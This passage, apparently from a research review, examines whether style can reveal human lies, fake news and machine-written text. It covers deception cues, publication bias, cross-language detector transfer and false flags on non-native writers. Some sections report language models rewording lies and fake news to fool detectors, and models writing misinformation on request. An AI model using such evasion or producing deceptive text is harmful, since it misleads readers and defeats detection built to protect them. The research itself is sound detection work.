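Their features included short sequences of letters and function words, readability scores, the share of quoted words and the length of paragraphs. They always tested on publishers that were not in the training set, so a detector couldn't succeed by learning CNN's house style.

Hyperpartisan articles were fairly easy to detect, with an F1 of 0.78. A detector trained only on right-wing and mainstream articles still classified 74% of left-wing articles as hyperpartisan. But within the hyperpartisan press, the best style-based detector of fake articles had an F1 of 0.46, lower than the 0.56 from calling every article fake. Its accuracy was 55%, lower than the 61% from calling every article true.

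The first result makes the second more convincing. The same features detected a property that showed in the writing, across publishers and political sides, so the failure on fake news probably wasn't due to a crude method. However, that test was of detecting falsehood rather than lying, because the journalists rated the claims and nobody asked the writers what they believed.

A researcher who took true articles from the mainstream sites and false ones from the partisan sites could easily have built a detector of partisanship and mistaken it for an impressive detector of fake news. About 97% of the fakes came from hyperpartisan publishers, so a perfect detector of partisanship would catch nearly every fake in the whole collection, but 61% of the articles it flagged would be true.

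Language models' judgements of whether news is fake can also depend on the kind of story. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested four models on genuine articles from one collection. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of wrongly labelling stories as fake was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment than for hard news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Rewriting the entertainment stories in the style of hard news made only small and inconsistent differences, so DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 were probably responding to the subject more than to the style.

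### Small studies and large cues

The cues may also have been weaker from the start than studies suggested. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* summarises a 2019 analysis by Luke of the literature on cues to deception. Luke found that raters had a lot of freedom in how they scored a cue, that researchers tended to leave out non-significant results, and that the share of significant results was much higher than studies of that size should produce.

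Small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. Suppose a cue differs by 0.2 standard deviations between honest and deceptive accounts, and many researchers each compare 50 honest accounts with 50 deceptive ones. Chance will typically move each study's estimate by about 0.2 in either direction. An estimate has to be about 0.4 or more to count as significant, which happens in roughly one study in six. Those studies will report an average effect of about 0.5, two and a half times the true one. If journals publish only those studies, a weak cue will seem to have been successfully replicated many times.

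In psychology, smaller studies tend to report larger effects. Kühberger, Fritz and Scherndl (2014), in *Publication Bias in Psychology*, randomly sampled 1,000 articles from all areas of the field and found a correlation of −0.45 between sample size and effect size.

Luke's first problem matters less for stylometry, because software counts the words, leaving raters no freedom in scoring. The second may matter more, since a program such as LIWC produces dozens of numbers per text and a researcher can report only the few that distinguished lies from truths. Hauch's comparison of published and unpublished studies found little sign that publication bias had inflated the averages. That is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison can't reveal cues that researchers measured and never reported. The pooled effects, already small, therefore seem more likely to be too high than too low.

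### Lies about events, and lies with consequences

DEFABEL is a harsh test of the cues, and their defenders can fairly object that it is the wrong one. Most of the theories concern people who invent an experience. People can argue about camels without having experienced anything, so they have no remembered sights and sounds to describe, and liars have no checkable details to avoid. The subject also gives writers little reason to say "I". DEFABEL tests cognitive load theory more fairly, but the honest writers also had to write a persuasive argument on request, which may have been just as much work as lying.

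The stakes were low too. As far as participants knew, arguing badly would lose them only a 50-cent or 50-pence bonus, which everyone received in the end. They may not even have been lying in the ordinary sense, since the researchers assigned them a side, as in a formal debate. Velutharambath and colleagues accept much of this. They suggest that the demands of persuasive writing hide any traces disbelief would otherwise leave, and that their findings may not apply to emotional or high-stakes lies.

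DEFABEL is therefore strong evidence against the idea that disbelief always shows in the prose, but much weaker evidence against the narrower idea that people describe invented experiences differently from real ones. Two studies support the narrower idea. In Soldner and colleagues' study of phone owners, accuracy was 60% to 70% when honest and fake reviews came from the same source. Kleinberg and Verschuere collected people's plans for the coming week and reached 69% with LIWC's categories, as Loconte and colleagues report. Those scores are modest, and each comes from training and testing on one kind of text.

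Researchers have collected testimony from real trials, where the stakes are high, but these collections are small and tend to rely on the verdict to label who lied. If a jury convicted a defendant partly because the testimony sounded evasive, a detector trained on that label will learn what sounds evasive to juries. Online games such as *Diplomacy*, where players deceive each other to win, provide clearer labels and some incentive to lie well, although the stakes are much lower than in a trial.

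Better evidence would need accounts whose truth is known from something other than the text, such as purchase records for reviews or camera footage for statements about an accident. Researchers could buy fake reviews from the companies that sell them, as Martens and Maalej did by posing as customers, and compare them with confirmed customers' reviews of the same businesses on the same site. Where possible, the same person should write an honest account and a false one, with money depending on whether readers believe it. The researchers would also have to specify in advance which cues they will test. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of Hauch's average for exclusive words, they would need about 270 honest and 270 deceptive accounts, or about 400 of each if they tested five cues with effects of that size.

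They would need several such collections, from different teams and about different kinds of event, all in one language at first because some cues reverse between cultures. A detector could then be trained on reviews and accident statements and tested on, say, false alibis by people whose writing was not in its training data. If it scored 65% there, lying would have a general style, though a faint one. If it scored 50% while a detector trained on alibis scored 65%, the traces would be real but specific to each kind of lie, and every new use would need its own set of confirmed lies.

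## Do style cues hold in other languages and for second-language writers?

Apart from DEFABEL, where no cue was significant in either German or English, the evidence on lying so far comes almost entirely from English. It may not apply to other languages, because languages differ in what writers have to state and cultures may differ in what liars try to hide. Detectors of machine text have an advantage here because the same few models write in dozens of languages.

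### The missing "I"

English needs the pronoun in "I have a complaint", but Spanish can use "tengo" alone for "I have" because the verb ending shows who is speaking. Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues (2021), in *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension*, point out that Italian, Greek and Romanian also let speakers drop the pronoun. A program that counts the Spanish word for "I" would miss many of a writer's references to themselves, so it can't test whether people lying in Spanish refer to themselves less often.

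A better dictionary can partly fix this. *Cross-cultural Deception Detection* (Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea, 2014) lists "tengo" and "soy" ("I am") as sample words from the self category in the Spanish version of LIWC. Papantoniou and colleagues instead translated their English pronoun lists, which makes their pronoun results for Spanish and Romanian hard to interpret. Other cues have no equivalent in some languages. Russian and Polish, for example, have no articles to count.

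The few results from Asian languages are mixed. In earlier research that Papantoniou and colleagues review, players who lied in Chinese in the party game Werewolf used more third-person pronouns, as distancing theory predicts, but no fewer first-person ones. In a Japanese study, only one of the word-based features helped.

### Whom the liar protects

Distancing theory assumes that liars want to protect themselves. This may be truer in individualist cultures, which prize independence, than in collectivist ones, which put the group first. A liar who mainly wants to keep family and friends out of the lie might say "I" more and "they" less.

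*Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others* (Taylor, Larner and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 320 people in North West England, after a 2014 pilot with 60 people. Participants described themselves as Black African, South Asian, White European (mostly Polish) or White British, with 80 in each group. Each wrote one true and one false account in English, about either an experience or an opinion. The researchers promised £5 each to the writer and the writer's community centre if a partner mistook the false account for the true one.

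The prediction held for lies about experiences. Black African liars increased their use of first-person pronouns the most, and White British liars reduced it the most. Third-person pronouns showed roughly the opposite pattern. Lies about opinions showed no trend, and even for experiences the effect was small. The correlation between a group's place on the scale from collectivist to individualist and the change in first-person pronouns was −0.15, so culture accounted for about 2% of the variation. The paper reports a similar reversal for sensory details, but the signs of those correlations are the opposite of what it describes.

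Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea collected honest and false essays from the United States, India and Mexico, and in all three countries the honest writers referred to themselves more. This seems to contradict the reversal, but the essays gave opinions on abortion and the death penalty or described feelings about a best friend, and Taylor and colleagues found no reversal for opinions either. The Indian result is also doubtful. Four of the five scores for honest Indian writers match the American ones to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error, and Papantoniou and colleagues found no significant difference in first-person pronouns in the same Indian essays.

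Papantoniou and colleagues also report a reversal, and suggest that its cause is cultural. Words about space were associated with honesty in their English collections but with lying in the Mexican and Romanian essays. However, all their collections from collectivist cultures were essays, and most of those from individualist cultures were reviews. In the American essays, which covered the same subjects as the Mexican and Romanian ones, spatial words were also associated with lying. The difference between essays and reviews explains the reversal at least as well as culture does.

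A cue can mislead a detector even if lying shifts it in the same direction in every culture. According to Papantoniou and colleagues, a 2018 study by Leal and colleagues of British, Chinese and Arab interviewees found larger differences between cultures than between liars and truth-tellers. In an invented example, "I" makes up 8% of honest people's words and 7% of liars' words in one culture, but 6% and 5% in another. Lying lowers the rate by one percentage point in both, but a detector that flags anyone below 7.5% would do well in the first culture and accuse most honest people in the second.

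Human judges have a similar problem. In three studies that Papantoniou and colleagues list, people were right 54% to 59% of the time about speakers from their own culture and 49% to 51% of the time about speakers from another. Observers also tend to mistake truthful second-language speakers for liars, according to research described in *Cultural differences in the efficacy of unexpected questions, sketching, and timeline methods*.

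### From one country's lies to another's

Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea used LIWC to apply a detector trained in one language to another language. The English and Spanish dictionaries have the same categories, so a classifier trained on the category counts in English essays can classify Spanish ones. The table shows its accuracy with LIWC's grammatical categories, such as pronouns and negations; guessing would give 50%.

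| Tested on | Trained on the same country | Trained on the US | Trained on India |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 69.6% | – | 60.9% |
| India | 60.1% | 59.6% | – |
| Mexico | 72.8% | 64.9% | 59.3% |

Some signal does carry over between countries, but these are the most favourable figures in the paper. With all of LIWC's categories, the four transfers scored between 52.5% and 61.3%. The 72.8% for Mexico is also unreliable, because the paper gives identical results for the essays on abortion and on the death penalty.

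The low score in the Indian row isn't mainly a failure of transfer, since a detector trained on American essays did almost as well on Indian essays as one trained on Indian essays. Papantoniou and colleagues also found the Indian lies harder to detect. Fifteen of their cues differed significantly between honest and false American essays, but only three did in the Indian ones. They suggest that Indians may lie differently, or that people writing in a second language have fewer ways to vary their English and so write much the same whether or not they are lying. There was still some signal in the Indian essays, since a neural network that also received the cues reached 70% on them, though on only about 120 test texts.

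That network was a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT. The researchers also fine-tuned a multilingual BERT, which had learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages, on one collection at a time and tested it on the others:

| Trained on | Tested on | What changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| American essays | Mexican essays | Language and country | 69.9% |
| American essays | Indian essays | Country | 60.0% |
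| Other English texts, mostly reviews | American essays | Subject and type of text | 51.0% |
| Dutch reviews | American essays | Language, country, subject and type of text | 48.6% |

Keeping the subjects and changing the language did far less harm than keeping the language and changing the subjects. The Dutch failure is telling because Dutch lies were easy to detect with Dutch training data, where the same network reached 75% to 80%. (The researchers tried Russian too, but their multilingual detectors failed even with Russian training data, so those results say little about transfer.)

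The cues that carry over from English to Spanish may therefore reflect the assignment more than the style of lying. In a separate word-based analysis, the strongest sign of honesty was "my best" in the pooled English texts and "mi mejor", which means the same, in the Mexican essays. Both phrases presumably come from "my best friend", one of the three assigned subjects. The paper's text describes the Spanish phrase as a sign of lying, but its table lists it under honesty. A detector that learned this phrase could work in any language where researchers set the same essay, but it would be useless on hotel reviews.

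### Machine text in 22 languages

Detectors of machine text do much better across languages, although some cues still reverse, such as the descriptiveness of German hotel reviews in *MAiDE-up*. The first large test collection was MULTITuDE (2023), which has 74,081 news texts in 11 languages. Rao and colleagues trained detectors on one of its languages at a time and tested them on the others. Detectors trained on Ukrainian worked well on Russian, and vice versa. Detectors also transferred well between Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan. Those trained on English worked only moderately well on Dutch and German, its closest relatives in the collection. Rao and colleagues attribute the pattern to language families and scripts.

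In *MultiSocial*, Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 22 languages and to social media posts, which are short and informal. They had seven language models paraphrase each human post three times. For the transfer test, they used Telegram posts and trained seven detectors on English, Spanish, Russian or an equal mixture of the three. The table gives the average AUC for some of the test languages, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

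| Tested on | Trained on English | Trained on Spanish | Trained on Russian | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Spanish | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Catalan | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Russian | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ukrainian | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Dutch | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Hungarian | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
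| Chinese | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Training a detector on a related language helps. Spanish is the best single training language for Catalan, and Russian is the best for Ukrainian. But detectors trained on English did better on Hungarian, which is unrelated to English, than on Dutch, which is closely related. Detectors scored higher on Hungarian than on Dutch whatever the training language, so the Hungarian texts themselves must be easier to classify.

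DetectLLM-LRR, a zero-shot detector based on word probabilities, had an AUC of 0.94 on Hungarian, 0.79 on Irish and 0.74 on Scottish Gaelic. Language models may write worse Hungarian because they were trained on less of it, and so leave more obvious traces. But that alone doesn't explain the lower scores on Irish and Scottish Gaelic, since models have even less text in those languages. The model that supplies the probabilities may have been trained on too little Gaelic to estimate them well, or the Hungarian human posts may be unusual in some way. Macko and colleagues did not separate these possibilities.

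The mixture's results on Chinese support the sceptics' account of how detectors fail. Adding Spanish and Russian raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.86, with no Chinese examples and no increase in the total amount of training data. A detector trained only on English can rely on quirks of English, but training on three languages forces it to use features they share. For three of the seven detectors, however, the gain from mixing languages was not statistically significant in any language.

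More recent results are better still. In *DetectRL-X* (2026), a fine-tuned multilingual model, mDeBERTa, averaged an F1 of 97% when the test language differed from the training language, about two points lower than within a language. Its F1 stayed above 95% on Arabic, Russian and Chinese. But when the task was to sort texts into three classes instead of two, its average across languages was 76%, about 20 points lower than within a language. The difference between human and machine text seems to carry over between languages better than finer distinctions do.

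Detection scores for different languages are often not comparable. *CEAID* (2025), a benchmark for Central European languages, notes that two of the main multilingual competitions used different generators and types of text for different languages. A detector may score low on one language just because its texts came from a model that is harder to detect.

### What a script does to perplexity

Detectors based on word probabilities work less well on non-Latin scripts. In DetectRL-X, their performance fell by about 17% on Arabic, Russian and Chinese. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) attributes this to the tokeniser, the program that cuts a text into tokens before a language model reads it. Tokenisers trained mainly on English tend to keep common English words whole but break words in other scripts into fragments.

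This matters because such detectors usually average over tokens, not words. Suppose a language model gives every word in two texts a probability of 1 in 20. If each word in the first text is one token, the text's perplexity is 20. If each word in the second text is four tokens, the word's probability is split across them, and the text's perplexity is the fourth root of 20, or about 2.1. The second text therefore looks far more predictable and more machine-like, even though its words are just as probable as those in the first.

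A threshold set on English texts would then be wrong for the other script. AUC within one language can hide this, because the fragments shift the scores of human and machine texts together and leave their order mostly intact. In *MultiSocial*, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.79 on Greek and 0.80 on English, but a user who applied the English threshold to both could still get very different error rates.

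Luminol-AIDetect compares a text's perplexity with that of a shuffled copy. Both versions go through the same tokeniser, so much of the distortion it introduces should cancel out. In reported tests across 18 languages, the detector flagged almost no human texts as machine-written and missed 8.7% of machine texts on average, though the miss rate varied a lot. At least part of the trouble detectors have in other languages therefore comes from how they calculate their scores, not from a lack of machine style in those languages.

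### Second-language writers of English

False positives are most likely when a person's writing has the features a detector uses to identify machine text. Someone with a limited English vocabulary chooses common words and familiar constructions, which a language model can easily predict. The text therefore has low perplexity, which a detector can mistake for a sign of machine writing.

In a 2023 study that forms a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as machine-written, but almost no essays by American eighth-graders. The worst detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

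The two groups differed in more than their first language, including their age and the task they were set, so Liang and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence of the cause. They asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and false flags fell sharply. When they had it simplify the American essays, false flags rose.

Turnitin responded that a significant gap between native and non-native writers appeared only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Turnitin sells its detector to universities, so it has an interest in this result. The finding is plausible because a detector has less to average over in a short text, but the gap would still affect students with shorter assignments.

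The largest recent study is *Style as a Confound* by Park, Jeong and Kim (2026). It used 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic papers and application essays, along with versions that native speakers had corrected for the editing company Wordvice, where one of the researchers works. About 105,000 of the pairs date from 2018 to 2022, so it is fairly safe to assume that people wrote them. These are the shares of that group that six of the 13 detectors wrongly flagged:

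| Detector | Original version | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The study had no native writers for comparison, so the high rates don't show bias against second-language writers. OpenAI's detector also flagged 95% of the human passages in Jabarian and Imas's test, so it seems to flag nearly everybody. The study's researchers converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold for every detector, which evidently made no sense for GLTR. The study also had no machine text, so Binoculars' near-zero rate doesn't prove that it is a good detector, because it had nothing to miss.

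The comparison between versions is more useful, because the author and content stay the same. If detectors generally penalised non-native English, correcting it should reduce false flags. Correction reduced them for MAGE, a neural classifier, by 9 points in one of the paper's tables and 13 in another, but increased them by 5 or 6 points for Fast-DetectGPT, which uses word probabilities. More heavily edited documents tended to show larger shifts, although the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's scores.

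Fast-DetectGPT's result seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, who found that more native-sounding wording reduced false flags. But ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, while the Wordvice editors mostly left the range of vocabulary alone. In a sample of 6,000 pairs, lexical diversity rose only from 0.407 to 0.412. The editors corrected grammar and unnatural phrasing, which Park and colleagues suggest made the text more predictable. Second-language writing can thus look machine-written because its vocabulary is narrow, but also human because its phrasing is unusual. A detector's error rate depends on which of these it weighs more.

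A detector trained on text from recent models could even be less likely to flag second-language writers. Shan and colleagues found that machine text now has a more varied vocabulary than human text, so a detector that relies on this feature should tend to classify writing with a narrow vocabulary as human. It is still unclear whether commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero do this, because Park and colleagues tested only publicly available ones.

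The newer detectors create a different risk for second-language writers, who have more reason than most people to ask a chatbot to improve their English. The detectors of 2023 were less likely to flag an honest essay after such editing. But EditLens, which looks for machine editing, detected 76% of edited texts in Shan and colleagues' study, so a student who wrote every argument unaided could now be flagged for having the wording improved.

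## When a machine writes both, can style tell false text from true?

An honest newspaper and a propagandist can use the same language model, so to know which to believe, a reader needs a detector that separates the model's false text from its true text. Theories of lying give little reason to expect a style-based detector to do this. They explain a liar's style by effort, unease or missing memories, but a language model picks probable words in the same way whether the result is true or false.

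### One model, two kinds of user

Before chatbots were common, Schuster, Shah and colleagues argued in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) that people may write differently when they lie, but a language model writes in much the same style whatever its user intends. A style-based detector could therefore recognise the model and still fail to tell an honest user's text from a dishonest one's. The claim that people write differently when they lie looks weaker now, but the argument about models doesn't depend on it. Style does still identify models. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), each Claude, GPT and Gemini model it compared writes most like another model from the same company.

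Schuster and colleagues ran two experiments with Grover, a 2019 news generator that also works as a detector, training the detector separately for each. In the first, they gave Grover a CNN article and a question, and it generated a one-sentence answer. People discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false. A responsible user would publish only the true answers and a malicious user only the false ones. One article described Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández, defending a tax on grain exports. Asked who had appealed for dialogue and respect, Grover wrongly named one of the president's opponents, but it correctly answered a question about what farmers thought of the tax.

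The detector labelled 71% of the answers correctly, compared with 51% for always guessing the larger class. Part of that gain came from answer length. An answer counted as false if it contained even one false statement, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length was right 56% of the time. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy was 62%. Some of the remaining gain may have come from content rather than style. The researchers gave the detector the article along with the answer. They removed the sentence that best matched the answer, but the detector could sometimes have used mismatches between the answer and the rest of the article.

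The second experiment started from New York Times articles. The researchers deleted "not" or "no" in some places and added it in others, using GPT-2 to find places where a negation would sound natural. In one article, an added "not" made Betsy DeVos, the nominee for education secretary, suggest that some school officials should *not* be allowed to carry guns to defend against grizzly bears. The total number of negations stayed the same, so counting them wouldn't reveal which articles had been altered. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detector was right 53% of the time when an article had two changes and 65% when it had six or ten.

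This experiment tests machine style only weakly, because journalists wrote almost every word of both versions. It does show that adding one short word can reverse a claim and make a text false while leaving sentence length, vocabulary and grammar almost unchanged. Some of the labels are also doubtful, because the added negation changed the meaning in only 60% of the altered passages that human judges took for real.

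The same detector did much better at recognising who had written a text:

| What the detector had to separate | What differed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with one sentence added by GPT-2, and articles without | Author | 95% |
| Grover's answers and human answers | Author | 83% |
| Grover's false answers and Grover's true answers | Truth | 71% |
| Articles with two inverted statements, and the originals | Truth | 53% |

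Comparing 95% with 71% overstates the difference, because the two figures come from different generators and different tasks. Comparing 83% with 71% is fairer, because Grover wrote the machine answers in both cases. Even the 83% may overstate how well the detector recognises machine style, because the human answers were phrases copied from the article and the detector could have learned to recognise copied phrases. The 95% also depended on training with examples from the same generator. Without them, the detector caught only 1% of the articles that GPT-2 extended by a sentence.

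Two volunteers also judged about 100 of Grover's answers. One had only the text, like the detector, and reached an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. The other could look things up and reached 0.84. With one person in each condition, some of that gap may reflect differences between the two people. Still, looking things up should help, since the style of Grover's sentence could not reveal who had really appealed for dialogue in Argentina.

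Schuster and colleagues concluded that detecting machine-made misinformation requires checking a text's claims against other sources, preferably while also considering where the story came from and who is spreading it. They also called for test collections that include honest machine-written text.

### How machine style comes to count as fake

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, fine-tuned ten neural networks to detect fake celebrity news. The training articles were real and fake stories written by people, plus fake stories that ChatGPT had written from the headlines and summaries of the human fakes. The training set had no true machine-written stories, but the researchers also tested the networks on real articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The table shows the share of each kind of article that the networks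 labelled correctly.

| Kind of article | RoBERTa (large version) | Range across the ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Real, by people | 81% | 80–93% |
| Fake, by people | 78% | 56–78% |
| Fake, by ChatGPT | 99.9% | 98–99.9% |
| Real, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 24% | 24–58% |

The first three rows suggest that machine-made fake news is easy to detect, and the last row shows why. The paraphrases told the same true stories as the originals, but RoBERTa labelled 76% of them fake, compared with 19% of the real articles by people. It had learned to associate ChatGPT's style with falsehood. It must have used other cues too, or it would have labelled nearly every paraphrase fake.

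Adding true paraphrases to the training data largely fixed the problem. RoBERTa then labelled 91% of the paraphrased articles correctly, and its accuracy on human fakes rose from 78% to 84%. The other nine networks also got at least 89% of the paraphrased articles right. However, the paper's before-and-after comparison leaves out real articles by people and fake articles by ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether accuracy on those fell.

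Su and colleagues also trained a logistic regression classifier on hand-counted features, such as punctuation, parts of speech and emotional words. It caught 96% of ChatGPT's fakes but only 47% of human-written ones. When they dropped the features that differed between the two kinds of fake, it caught 87% and 54%, and its accuracy on real human articles fell from 77% to 72%. Much of the classifier's apparent skill at detecting fake news had therefore come from recognising ChatGPT.

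A detector can also learn the opposite rule and treat machine style as a sign of truth. In their second paper of 2023, which sorts news by both author and truth, Su and colleagues varied the mix of training articles. When every true article was a ChatGPT paraphrase and every fake one came from a person, RoBERTa caught only 4% of ChatGPT's fakes. When ChatGPT supplied a third of the fake training articles, RoBERTa caught 98%. When the true articles came half from people and half from ChatGPT, a detector that had seen only human fakes caught 20% of ChatGPT's fakes, and one that had seen only ChatGPT's fakes caught 26% of the human ones. ChatGPT's style was the same in all these experiments, so how the detector classified it depended on who had written the true and false training articles.

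But Su and colleagues also found that a detector trained only on human articles, true and false, could separate ChatGPT's fakes from its paraphrases of real news almost as well as it separated the human articles. Its training data contained no machine text, so it couldn't have learned to equate machine style with either label. For this reason, they recommend training on human articles alone, at least when the detector will judge the same kind of news.

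But the detector may have relied on subject matter rather than a style of falsehood. ChatGPT wrote its fake stories from the headlines of human-written fakes, and its true stories by paraphrasing human-written ones. If fake gossip favours certain celebrities or subjects, the machine versions would share that difference, and a detector could use it to classify both human and machine text.

A test on political news from another collection makes it less likely that subject matter fully explains the results. Across five networks, accuracy on paraphrased real articles fell by only 2 to 6 percentage points. Accuracy on ChatGPT's fakes fell by up to 22 points in four networks and rose by 8 in the fifth. Accuracy on real articles written by people fell by as much as 52 points. The test included only 97 fakes and 132 paraphrases, but the networks seem to have learned something about machine-written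 text that also applies to the new collection.

It may have been a shortage of detail. When ChatGPT paraphrased a real article, its input included the names, dates and quotations, but when it wrote a fake, it had only a headline and a short summary and had to invent the rest. Reality monitoring similarly predicts that people's invented stories contain less detail. A detector that responds to missing detail would be detecting the lack of a source rather than falsehood. It would probably tend to label an accurate article that ChatGPT had written from a headline as false, and a paraphrase of a detailed hoax as true.

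### The same story in another style

If detectors rely on style, rewording a story without changing its content should change their verdicts. In 2023 Wu, Guo and Hooi had language models rewrite fake news in the style of reputable outlets. According to Lai, this lowered the F1 of leading detectors by up to 38%. The three researchers also built SheepDog, a detector meant to give the same verdict however a story is worded.

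Lai's own experiment, from May 2026, tested whether changing the style of true stories would stop language models from calling them fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote 50 real entertainment stories as hard news, and four models judged both versions from the text alone. DeepSeek wrongly called five of the originals fake. It also called five of the rewrites fake, correcting three of its earlier errors but making three new ones. GPT-5.2 went from 11 errors to 16, with two corrected and seven new, a split that could easily arise by chance. DeepSeek's changes may also be noise. When Lai gave it 249 true stories that it had earlier called fake, with the same instructions and no rewriting, it gave a different verdict on 94 of them.

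The experiment also changed the writer along with the style. The original articles were written by humans and the rewrites by a machine, so any distrust of machine prose could have cancelled out the benefit of a more sober style. Fifty stories are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Changing DeepSeek's instructions helped it more than changing the stories did. When Lai told it to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news, it corrected 77 of 155 false alarms and still caught about as many fakes.

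One possible reason style mattered so much more in the 2023 attack is that a network trained on labelled news relies on whatever style went with the labels, while a general-purpose model's verdict also depends on how plausible the story sounds. Even so, with the ordinary instructions, DeepSeek caught only 51% of the fake entertainment stories.

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to separate true accounts of personal experience from invented ones, which it did with 78% accuracy. People and the language model Llama 3.3 then reworded accounts that the network had classified correctly with high confidence, trying to change the classification. They had up to ten attempts each and saw the network's score after every one. Without mentioning deception, the researchers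 also asked Llama to paraphrase the accounts once.

| Who rewrote the account | Lies that then passed as true | Truths that then passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama, first attempt only | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama, plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

People could make a true account look like a lie by removing sensory and contextual detail and adding words about thinking, and they could make a lie look true by doing the opposite. Llama shifted these features towards those typical of true accounts whichever way it was told to go. This fits Schuster and colleagues' view that a model writes in the same style whatever the purpose. The instructions did have some effect, though, since Llama disguised lies better when told to disguise them than when told only to paraphrase.

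The plain paraphrase matters most for ordinary use, because few people who post fake reviews can see a detector's score and try ten times. After a single paraphrase, the network still caught about 65% of the lies and classified the rest as true. Any rewording might have caused some of these misses, since the researchers had picked accounts on which the network was unusually confident. But they picked the true accounts in the same way, and paraphrasing hardly affected those. One pass through a language model therefore weakens the signs of invention but doesn't remove them all.

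Pfründer and colleagues tested only one detector, and Llama was the most effective of the three models they tried as attackers. Still, their detector, which was trained on people's accounts of their lives, classified machine prose as honest, whereas the networks trained on human news and ChatGPT's fakes classified it as false. A liar who has a chatbot tidy up a story could therefore gain or lose credibility depending on which detector is used.

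### Vague phrases on request

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) offers some evidence that a model's misinformation has a style of its own. In the study, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B wrote paragraphs on five subjects, including elections, health and finance, under instructions that were either neutral or requested misinformation. The requested misinformation averaged between 0.9 and 1.7 vague references per paragraph, depending on the subject, such as "many residents", "local officials" and "in recent months". The neutral paragraphs had none. The misinformation also tended to use shorter words, a difference that was significant in nine of the ten combinations of model and subject.

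Each comparison held the model and the subject constant, so neither can explain the difference. The finding also resembles the verifiability approach's prediction that human liars avoid checkable details. The finding seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues directly.

Style may not tell false text from true, because a request for misinformation doesn't always produce anything false. Kanaan and colleagues checked 150 paragraphs from a separate, much larger set that four other models had written in response to such requests. They judged 114 to be true, 28 unverifiable and eight misleading. None was verifiably false, which suggests that at most about 2.5% of the set was false. When the two checkers assessed the same paragraph, they often disagreed about whether it was true or merely unverifiable, but they always agreed on whether it was a problem.

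Nobody checked the truth of the paragraphs in which the researchers counted vague phrases. If those paragraphs were similar to the checked ones, most of them weren't false either, and the phrases came from the request to mislead. This inference is uncertain because the two sets came from different models, and an automatic judge had already selected the checked paragraphs for sounding credible.

Vagueness may partly explain why so little was false. "Many residents have raised concerns in recent months" is true of almost any town. A model asked to mislead people about an event it knows little about can comply by insinuating something, without stating a fact that could be wrong. A vague paragraph can still mislead, so the phrases might help to find slanted text even if they don't indicate whether its statements are true.

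In Schuster and colleagues' first experiment, Grover received the same kind of instruction every time, and only the truth of its answers varied. The detector found a modest difference, some of which came from length. In Kanaan and colleagues' comparison, the instruction varied and truth may have varied very little, but the difference in wording was obvious. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's style depends more on what the user asked for than on whether the result is true.

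A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would give a model true details in some cases and false details in others, and combine each with a neutral instruction and with a request to mislead. The vague phrases would be a sign of the request if they appeared whenever the model was asked to mislead, even with true details, and a sign of falsehood if they appeared with the false details under both instructions.

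The difference matters because a dishonest user doesn't need to mention misinformation. Someone could ask for a news item saying that the town hall will close on Friday, when it won't. Because the user has supplied the place and the day, the model doesn't need to use vague wording, and it would presumably write the item just as it would a true one. Honest writers also use phrases such as "local officials". Kanaan and colleagues' comparison included no human journalism, so it can't show how often a detector based on these phrases would flag an ordinary news report.

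### Reviews by a machine that bought nothing

Recognising machine-written text can be enough to identify some fake product reviews, because a review that a chatbot made up is fake whatever it says. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers can spot such reviews. They showed 288 UK adults a set of 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 that ChatGPT o1 had written from product information. ChatGPT had been told to include slang and misspellings and to vary the length of the reviews.

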